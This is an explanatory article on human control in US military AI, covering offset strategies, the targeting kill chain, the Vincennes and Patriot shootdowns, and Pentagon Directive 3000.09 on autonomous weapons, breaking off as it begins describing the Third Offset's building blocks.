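# Human-machine teaming and human control in US military AI, from the Third Offset to 2026

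## Offsets, autonomy and human control: the terms explained

Human-machine teaming is a general term for people and machines sharing a military task. A pilot may direct uncrewed aircraft flying alongside, an analyst may work through a list of targets that software has ranked, and a ship's crew may watch a computer shoot down incoming missiles. In 2014 the Pentagon built a strategy on the idea, called the Third Offset, under which the United States would keep its military edge by joining people with intelligent machines while humans stayed in control. How much control people have depends on which parts of an attack the machine carries out and whether anyone has the time and knowledge to stop it.

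The Pentagon is the headquarters of the US Department of Defense and the usual short name for the department. It is currently the safer name to use, because the department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

### Two offsets before the third

An offset strategy is a plan to cancel an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers, with a different advantage, usually in technology and organisation. American strategists count two before 2014. Both were responses to the Soviet Union having larger conventional (non-nuclear) forces in Europe than the United States and its allies.

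The first offset dates from 1953. The Korean War had just shown what a large conventional war cost, Soviet forces in central Europe were growing, and American reinforcements would have to cross an ocean to meet them. The United States held a clear lead in nuclear weapons, so President Dwight Eisenhower's New Look policy shifted American defence from mass armies to nuclear deterrence. The accompanying doctrine was called "massive retaliation", according to an essay in War on the Rocks, and meant that even a non-nuclear Soviet attack might bring a nuclear response. This was cheaper than matching Soviet divisions. American nuclear superiority began to wane in the 1960s, according to The Diplomat's *A Tale of Two Offset Strategies* (2014), but presidents went on relying on the weapons to make up for Soviet numbers. Once the Soviet Union had drawn level, threatening to answer a conventional attack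 with nuclear weapons put American cities at risk too.

In the 1970s Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his under secretary William Perry began to fund longer-range guided weapons, stealth aircraft, and new surveillance systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* describes the approach as quality against quantity, since the United States could not afford to match the Soviets tank for tank.

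Assault Breaker, a demonstration programme that Perry gave to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, shows how the parts fitted together. Soviet armies planned to attack in successive echelons. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* explains that the second and third echelons would advance through any gap the first made in NATO's line. The American plan was to hit the rear echelons before they arrived. In Small Wars Journal's account, sensors would detect all three echelons as they formed and track them along their routes. Command posts would quickly turn the readings into target data and send them directly to missile and aircraft units, which would fire guided anti-tank munitions. In theory, these would be as accurate at their longest effective range as against targets in plain sight.

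None of the components was an offset by itself. A guided missile, for example, would have changed little in Germany without someone to supply its targets. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who championed the Third Offset, described all offsets as "operational and organizational constructs" in a public discussion recounted in Brookings' *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation*.

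The second offset took about twenty years to produce results, and it was never used against the opponent Brown and Perry had designed it for. It proved itself against Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Work himself conceded that America's conventional advantage had been over small regional powers. The success against Iraq is therefore good evidence that the network of sensors, command posts and guided weapons worked, but weaker evidence that it would work against an enemy able to jam or destroy parts of it.

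### One strike, step by step

Military planners still treat a strike as a chain from sensor to weapon. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that within the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), and later users added "engage" and "assess". Soldiers also call the six steps the "kill chain".

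The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the services, describes each of the six steps. The Pentagon has since revised the manual, but the 2018 edition is the latest publicly available. The steps belong mainly to what the manual calls dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets not scheduled in advance, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher that turns up where no one expected it.

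In the *find* step, a sensor, perhaps a drone's radar, detects the vehicle. Staff then decide whether to pursue it at once, keep watching it, leave it to slower planning for a later day, discard it, or put it on the no-strike list. Machines have done much of the detecting for decades. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz describe radars and other sensors that acquire possible targets and alert an operator to them.

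In the *fix* step, staff point more sensors at the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and they estimate how long it will remain open to attack. A computer may do the identifying here too. In air combat beyond visual range, a pilot has no image of the other aircraft and relies on the computer's identification, typically based on radar, along with speed, altitude and the signals friendly aircraft use to identify themselves.

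*Track.* A sensor follows the truck until the strike is over. If the sensor loses the truck, staff usually have to fix its position again and may have to find it again. Radars routinely track targets.

In the *target* step, somebody decides to attack. Staff check that attacking the launcher fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). They estimate the harm to nearby civilians and buildings, choose a weapon, and obtain approval. The many checks can make this step slow. Software can help rank targets, and a few weapons can select a target without a person's approval, using criteria that people have written beforehand.

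In the *engage* step, the order goes to the crew or unit that will fire, which must receive and understand it. Checks on the target's identity continue during the attack. After launch, a machine often steers the weapon. The German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then turned towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Computers also time some launches and detonations.

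In the *assess* step, staff make a first estimate of whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. After a confirmed miss, the commander may authorise a second shot. Scharre and Horowitz's list of engagement tasks that can be automated ends at detonation, before this step.

Machines can thus contribute to nearly the whole chain, and sometimes a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete all of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that finding and fixing may then happen almost together, with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process" before the shot. For fleeting targets, they advise commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance. Much of the case for automation also rests on saving minutes, mostly by shortening the step in which people do their checking.

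### Automation, autonomy and advice

Military writers often use "autonomy" in a plainer sense than everyday speech, where an autonomous machine is a clever one. Scharre and Horowitz define autonomy in its simplest form as the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input. By that definition, a landmine is autonomous once a soldier has armed it, even though its mechanism is simple.

"Autonomy" causes confusion because it can also refer to a machine's complexity. An automatic device, such as a tripwire, gives a simple mechanical response. An automated system, such as a modern programmable thermostat, follows more elaborate rules that a programmer has written. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for a machine that learns or directs itself, so that nobody could predict its behaviour just by inspecting its code. Scharre and Horowitz concede that no clear boundary separates the three,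 and that experts disagree about where a given system belongs.

They propose asking three separate questions about any system: how complex the machine is, what relation it has to a human controller, and which task it performs. The third question clarifies the most. A car that drives itself to an address its owner has typed in steers autonomously but doesn't choose its destination. Similarly, a drone may fly and land by itself while a person makes every decision to fire. The Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, accordingly focuses on who selects and engages the target. There is little agreement beyond that, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no consensus on what "autonomous weapons" means.

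A machine that acts also differs from one that advises. A decision-support tool finds, ranks or proposes targets or courses of action, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal. The tool fires nothing, so a person still formally makes the decision to strike. In practice the advice may determine that decision, as it can when a pilot has only the computer's information about what is out there. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. Pentagon planners worry about it, and the targeting manual they revised in April 2026 contains a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

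### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of deciding and acting, and three phrases describe the human's role in it. In the strike on the launcher, the difference between them is what a person does between the target step and the engage step.

With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement. For example, an officer reviews the evidence on a particular truck or group of trucks and orders the attack. Scharre and Horowitz include "fire and forget" homing missiles in this category because a person chose the target, even though the missile may be impossible to recall after launch. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch. The pilot then controls what the missile attacks only if the intended target is the only object in the seeker's field of view when it switches on, which depends on training and tactics as much as on the equipment.

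With a human *on the loop*, the machine selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Aegis system on ships and the Patriot batteries on land can work this way against missiles and aircraft. By 2015 at least 30 countries had such defensive systems or were developing them. They use this mode because a barrage can arrive faster than an operator can approve each shot. That speed also limits the person's ability to intervene. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that a supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to prevent the next one.

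When a human is *out of the loop*, no one can approve the engagement or stop it once the weapon is active. The Israeli Harpy is the standard example. It searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one that matches its parameters. The people who launch it know the area and the kind of target, but not which radar it will hit. If the launcher in our example had its own radar, a Harpy could carry out every step from find to engage without further input from its crew.

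Sources define even these phrases differently. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Read strictly, that definition would exclude the Harpy, because a person chooses the area and launches it. This narrower definition makes out-of-the-loop weapons look like a future development, but under Scharre and Horowitz's definition they have existed for decades. The US Navy had an anti-ship missile of this kind in the 1980s and withdrew it in the 1990s.

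US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although American officials often talk as if it did. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which may be accurate as a description of practice but not of the rules. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners advocate.

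### Doctrine, policy, law and procurement

The revised targeting manual and Directive 3000.09 differ in rank, and neither is a law. People arguing about human control often quote one kind of document as if it were another.

| | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Military staffs; for all services together, under the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Commanders and their staffs, who may depart from it in exceptional circumstances |
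| Policy | The president for the whole executive branch; the secretary or deputy secretary of defense for the Pentagon | The officials and forces under them, until the same leaders change it |
| Law | Congress, normally with the president's signature; governments together, by treaty | The Pentagon and its leaders, whatever their own policy |
| Procurement | The Pentagon asks for money and signs contracts; Congress authorises and appropriates the money | The government and the company, within the terms of the contract |

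Doctrine describes how forces should fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call their manual authoritative and expect commanders to follow it unless, in a commander's judgment, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The April 2026 revision also describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions (in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). The passage shows what senior officers expect, but it doesn't fund any weapon or waive any of the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires.

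Policy is quicker to change than law and applies only as far as the signer's authority extends. In 2026 an executive order directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office took the new name on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps' guidance on the order treats the new term as covering the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and leaves the rules on responsible use unchanged.

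The department's name shows the limits of policy, because only Congress can change it in law. President Donald Trump introduced "Department of War" as a second name by executive order. The order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), lets officials use the name in letters, ceremonies and non-statutory documents, but the names in statute remain controlling until the law changes. The House passed a defence bill with the new name on 22 July 2026, according to Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). In late October the Pentagon was still urging Congress to keep the provision in the final text, according to UA.News' *Pentagon urges Congress to enshrine Department of War name*.

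A defense secretary has only partial control over what the forces buy. On 30 September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, Project Agincourt, that sets out a path to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The president could create the command under an existing statute. The budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants for it may need new legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and the services would still spend most of the procurement money. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion through ordinary appropriations and another $350 billion through a separate bill that one party could pass alone. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed both sums as unresolved in mid-November, after the fiscal year had begun.

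## From air-defence accidents to Directive 3000.09, 1988–2023

The US Army's Patriot missiles and the Navy's ship-mounted guns, which can fire at incoming threats by themselves, date from the 1980s, as Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). Crews were there partly to catch mistakes, but they failed to in 1988 and again in 2003, for nearly opposite reasons.

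### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, which combines long-range radar and computers to track many aircraft at once, and this was one of the system's first uses in battle. A human was in the loop. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire, and Aegis did not choose the target.

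The ship's recordings show that the Vincennes' radar correctly tracked an aircraft inside the civilian air corridor, flying at an airliner's speed and climbing steadily. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reports that the crew had the same information on their screens, and that the crew of at least one other American ship nearby read it correctly. The Vincennes crew nevertheless told their captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

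The confusion began with an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers in one of several modes. The Airbus answered in Mode III, which airliners use. A member of the ship's crew also picked up a Mode II reply, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. He had aimed the query at Bandar Abbas, a military and civilian airfield, and it stayed aimed there as the Airbus flew away, so the reply may have come from another aircraft. Only one officer in the control room questioned the F-14 label, suggesting that the contact might be an airliner.

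Altitude reports were accurate until the Airbus was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the man relaying them reported that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire. The Airbus was above 13,000 feet and climbing. The inquiry could not explain this mistake. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Aegis had switched the Airbus to a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so when Rogers asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. This account is a popular retelling and should be treated with caution, but if it is right, the system's numbering contributed to the error.

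Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the contact. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time, one of its guns had jammed, and it was heeling over in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. The other information available to him fitted a late airliner as well as a fighter. The aircraft did not answer warnings on the military and emergency frequencies, it had taken off 27 minutes behind any scheduled airline departure, and it was three or four miles off the centre line of a corridor 20 miles wide.

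Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that the crew had misinterpreted the Aegis data on altitude, speed and bearing, and he pointed to stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings in an endorsement printed with the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He placed the principal responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner take off into a gunfight. Crowe found no culpable conduct on board and held that Aegis had performed as designed, since nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. But he wanted better displays, and after visiting a mock-up he wrote in the same volume that a captain should have some way of separating crucial information from other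 data.

Crowe had a stake in the review because he had first announced that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing at 400 to 475. Crowe's main argument also gives little support to the idea of a human check. The crew had labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and Crowe reasoned that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way even if nobody had mistaken it for one. If he was right, Rogers had to treat the plane as hostile unless somebody could disprove the label in under five minutes.

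Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 trusted their system when it was wrong. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. The battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer, and because part of their communications equipment had not arrived, they could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

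The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world and were far broader than the Iraqi threat justified. The rules of engagement were too loose to protect friendly aircraft from the error, and the Tornado's own IFF had probably failed. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, which amounted to teaching automation bias as good practice. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and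 also criticised its largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust the software.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's first general rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the version that replaced it on 25 January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre led the group that drafted the first version and comments on the second in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, according to Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Because the directive's two best-known interpreters helped to write it, they can explain its meaning well but are less independent when they judge its merits.

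Both versions are meant to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The glossary's causes of failure include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, software errors and unexpected battlefield situations. Together, these causes cover the Airbus and Tornado shootdowns.

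The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The second version also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, which leaves out most decision-support tools.

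The directive sorts the remaining weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank candidates, time the shot and steer to impact by itself. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

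Whether a person or the weapon selects the targets depends largely on the words "specific target group", which cover a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An officer who orders an attack on the column at the bridge has selected the targets. If the officer instead sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain type in the valley, the weapon selects the targets.

All of these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate". The clause also doesn't specify when they must exercise this judgment, so a commander may do so before launch by choosing the area, time and kind of target. Other clauses make this requirement more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further input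 from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch functions on and off. The people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive therefore defines autonomous weapons, exempts some from special approval and sets out how officials may approve the rest. It does not ban them or require a human "in the loop", a phrase that appears in neither version. Campaigners misread it early on. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) described a limit of up to ten years during which the Pentagon could use only non-lethal fully autonomous systems unless high officials waived the policy. It also found in the directive a basic requirement for a human "in the loop" for lethal force. The ten years matched the directive's administrative expiry date, 21 November 2022, when it would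 lapse unless renewed. Lethal defensive weapons were exempt from the start, and lethal offensive ones could be approved through the ordinary review without a waiver.

#### Testing

Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries countermeasures. They must also look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises when a system's parts interact with a complicated environment. For weapons that use AI, the 2023 version of the directive adds tests of whether engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

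Testing continues after the first operational trials. When engineers change the software, they must check that critical safety features have not been degraded and look for new operating states, such as a mode the weapon could not previously enter. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order further trials of any new states. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its operating environment that call for new tests. This duty is directly relevant to the Patriot case, where a general catalogue of threats did not suit the war being fought.

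Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate. It assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable.

#### Senior review, exemptions and waiver

Some autonomous weapons need high-level approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must agree before fielding. A working group of officials and military staff advises all four.

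The three officials first review a weapon when formal development begins, after the early work on maturing the technology. They check whether the design and plans leave room for human judgment, keep the weapon within limits of time and area, and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the fielding review, they look for evidence that trained people can use the weapon with appropriate judgment, that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly, and that somebody is monitoring for new sources of failure. A full legal review must also be complete. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so prototypes need this second review too.

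Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming a radar.

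Exempted weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews. The case for exempting defensive weapons is that dozens of militaries already use missile defences and broadly accept them, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes. A Patriot battery guarding a base would normally qualify for the exemption. Long experience with such weapons supports it, but that experience includes a Patriot battery shooting down a British Tornado in 2003.

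In cases of urgent military need, any official involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not change the standard of human judgment or the testing requirements, which are set out in other parts of the directive.

Outsiders have little evidence of how the review works in practice. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, and an official at a briefing in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Since exempt weapons never reach the reviewers, the absence of known reviews could mean that the Pentagon had built nothing that required approval, or that it had kept the approvals secret. Tan finds neither a report that the United States has deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon nor a direct statement from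 the Pentagon that it hasn't.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Clause | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the controls | "Human operator" | "Operator" |
| Target selection | The determination that someone or something "is to be engaged" | The identification of a target "for engagement" |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
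| AI | No provisions | Five ethical principles and specific tests |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets by themselves | No separate clause |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Protect crewed sites and platforms; may not select humans as targets | Select only materiel; may also protect uncrewed vehicles, and may stand apart from the site they defend |
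| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, plus research or acquisition according to the stage; vice chairman |
| Modified weapons | No detailed rule | New review if changes to algorithms, missions, targets or setting go substantially beyond the earlier approval |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |

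Under the five AI principles, systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last principle includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of the other additions are administrative, including a flow chart that shows officials whether a weapon needs senior review. The acquisition programme must now document any decision that a weapon is exempt from that review.

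Critics noticed that the 2023 directive dropped the word "human" from its definitions, and *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* treats the removal as one of the main changes. Its legal effect looks small, because the old and new glossaries both define an operator as a person. The new definition of target selection may matter more. It replaces a "determination" that something is to be attacked, which sounds like a decision, with an "identification", which software can plausibly make.

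The 2012 directive's lost-communications clause was a safeguard for armed drones, whose links an enemy can jam. It stated plainly that an ordinary drone must not select new targets when its link fails. The 2023 version dropped the clause, but a drone designed to do this still needs senior review, as it did in 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to act as an autonomous one. Designers now have to work out the restriction from the definitions.

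The 2023 version also changed little about human targets. The 2012 version exempted certain defensive weapons from approval but barred them from selecting people as targets, and the 2023 version has a similar effect because it limits them to materiel. Neither version forbids autonomous weapons that target people, but developers must seek approval for such a weapon unless it counts as semi-autonomous.

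The 2012 directive did not allow the waiver to set aside the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate clause, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the services to review the legality of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify. A deputy secretary could therefore use the waiver to excuse the senior officials from checking that a legal review exists, but not to excuse a service from conducting one.

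Supporters and critics of the directive agree that the revision changed little of substance. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported the Pentagon's position that the core was unchanged and that new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment required an update. Lawfare called the new version substantively similar but clearer about which weapons need scrutiny. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also saw no radical change, so it judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

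### Four weapons under the directive

A homing missile usually counts as semi-autonomous, and so needs no senior review, because the pilot selects the target. This holds even for a missile that locks on after launch, if crews follow procedures that make a wrong target unlikely. Horowitz described such a missile to Schneider. The pilot believes that an enemy radar is in a certain place and fires. No one can supervise or correct the missile in flight. Some distance later, its seeker switches on and finds a radar, and the missile destroys it, even though that radar might be on the roof of a school.

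The Phalanx, a ship's point-defence gun, can fire by algorithm at incoming missiles when there are too many for the crew to handle. In that mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because the gun selects the targets and a sailor can stop it. It defends a ship with people aboard and shoots at materiel, so it too is exempt. The exemption covers only that use, and a commander would need specific approval to use the same mode for an offensive attack.

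The Israeli Harpy, the loitering munition that searches an area for radars, is autonomous because its operators choose a class of target, and under the glossary a general class does not count as a specific target group. It also does not defend a base or a vehicle, so a US version would need both senior reviews. In its last moments the Harpy does much the same as Horowitz's missile, detecting a radar with its seeker and diving into it, but the pilot who fired the missile had a particular radar in mind. If the pilot had fired it into the area merely hoping that a radar would turn up, it would have been hard to call the missile semi-autonomous.

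A drone that has lost its radio link is semi-autonomous if it follows and strikes a vehicle that an operator selected before the link failed. It is autonomous if it searches for another vehicle and attacks it, and no operator can supervise it without a link. An armed drone built to search and attack in this way needs senior review, even if a pilot controls it nearly all of the time.

### Do the categories hold?

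These borderline cases support Tan's criticism, published in July 2026, that the directive's categories blur into each other. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones could search the area for tanks, but nobody has selected those tanks one by one, and some may never have belonged to the formation. If the swarm's attack then violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

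Tan also doubts that rules written for single weapons will suit networks of them. Software that proposes, tests and carries out a plan across many platforms might make the important choices before any one weapon is active, and it is unclear which existing definition would cover it.

In a 2016 statement that Tan recounts, the US mission to the United Nations said it had deliberately left the standard of human judgment vague because the right level varies with the setting. The crew of a ship's gun shooting at missiles over open sea has seconds to act, and there may be nothing else in the sky. A drone over a town may have an hour to wait, with civilians all around. A single rule for both would either risk making the gun useless or allow reckless use of the drone. The appropriate level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. Tan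 considers the rival standard of meaningful human control no more precise.

This is a good defence of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders must apply to situations that no drafter can foresee. It is a weaker defence of "specific target group", because that term determines whether a weapon needs senior review, and a developer with a tight schedule has a reason to read it broadly. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that autonomy is a spectrum and that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. They may be right about the technology, but the directive's flow chart still requires a yes or no at each step. Tan would keep the categories and add clearer limits and examples in the update the White House ordered in 2026, so that the brigade would know before launch whether its drones may go after the scattered tanks.

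## The Third Offset and its case for human-machine teams, 2014–2018

The Pentagon launched the Third Offset because China and Russia were acquiring the kind of guided weapons and sensor networks that had given American forces their advantage since the Gulf War. In a January 2015 speech, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, Work said that potential opponents had watched the United States fight two long wars, looked for weaknesses, and built weapons to exploit them. He listed new anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, long-range strike missiles, and ways to attack satellites and computer networks. China's defence budget had grown by double digits nearly every year for a decade. Some competitors, he added, stole the results of American research and went straight to development.

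Distance made the problem worse, since American forces usually have to cross an ocean before they can fight. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) distinguished two tasks. The force must first break into a region against an enemy whose long-range missiles are as dense and accurate as its own, and then fight there against equally advanced weapons. Planners call the first problem anti-access and the second area denial. The enemy will jam the force's signals and attack its computers throughout.

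Work's most concrete evidence came from eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their switching on a radio. Russian jamming brought down Ukrainian drones and turned shells with proximity fuses into duds. These were field reports relayed by an official seeking funding, but they describe Ukraine's opponents using the second offset's method of linking sensors quickly to weapons. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, had predicted this in 1993. Work blamed the slow US response partly on fourteen years of war in the Middle East.

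### From Hagel's list to Work's "big idea"

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the effort, under the name Defense Innovation Initiative, on 15 November 2014 at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) lists his priorities as robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3-D printing. Hagel reused the name of a 1973 study, the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, for a new search for technologies the department could develop within three to five years. He put Work in charge of the senior panel overseeing the initiative. In a memorandum of the same day, quoted in AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014), he also promised to improve the department's business operations.

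Hagel's list of technologies did not include human-machine teams. Breaking Defense took the robotics entries to mean machines that assess situations and decide by themselves, and explained miniaturisation as a benefit of taking "the bulky human being" out of a weapon. The practical reasons it gave were that remotely controlled drones needed many operators, whom the military could no longer afford, and constant radio links, which an enemy could jam. Both are reasons to build machines that depend less on people. Work's later emphasis on the human was therefore partly a choice about how to use the technology.

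Hagel's resignation became public nine days after the speech. CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014) described the initiative as Work's idea and credited Hagel with giving him political cover. Work had run CNAS, a Washington think tank, and written a study of robotic warfare there with Shawn Brimley. Ashton Carter, Hagel's successor, continued the initiative and kept Work in charge of it.

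A year after the launch, Work told the same forum that the "big idea" was human-machine collaboration and combat teaming. According to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*, the idea came from several planning efforts that looked at different periods, from the next few years to 2030 and beyond, and agreed about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Members of the Defense Science Board also told him that AI was at an inflection point, though they could not prove it.

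The experts agreed, but most of them were working on the same problem for the same department, and nobody had yet tested the idea in the field. Robert Work called his five components a hypothesis and wanted war games, experiments and demonstrations to test it before the Pentagon bought much.

### The five building blocks

Work planned to put all five into what he called a battle network. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels in April 2016, he explained the term using the British air defences of 1940. Radar and lookouts formed a sensor grid. Underground command posts, connected by telephone, formed a second grid that interpreted the reports and sent out orders. Fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons formed the "effects" grid. The Third Offset would add AI and autonomy to every part of such a network.

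#### Learning machines

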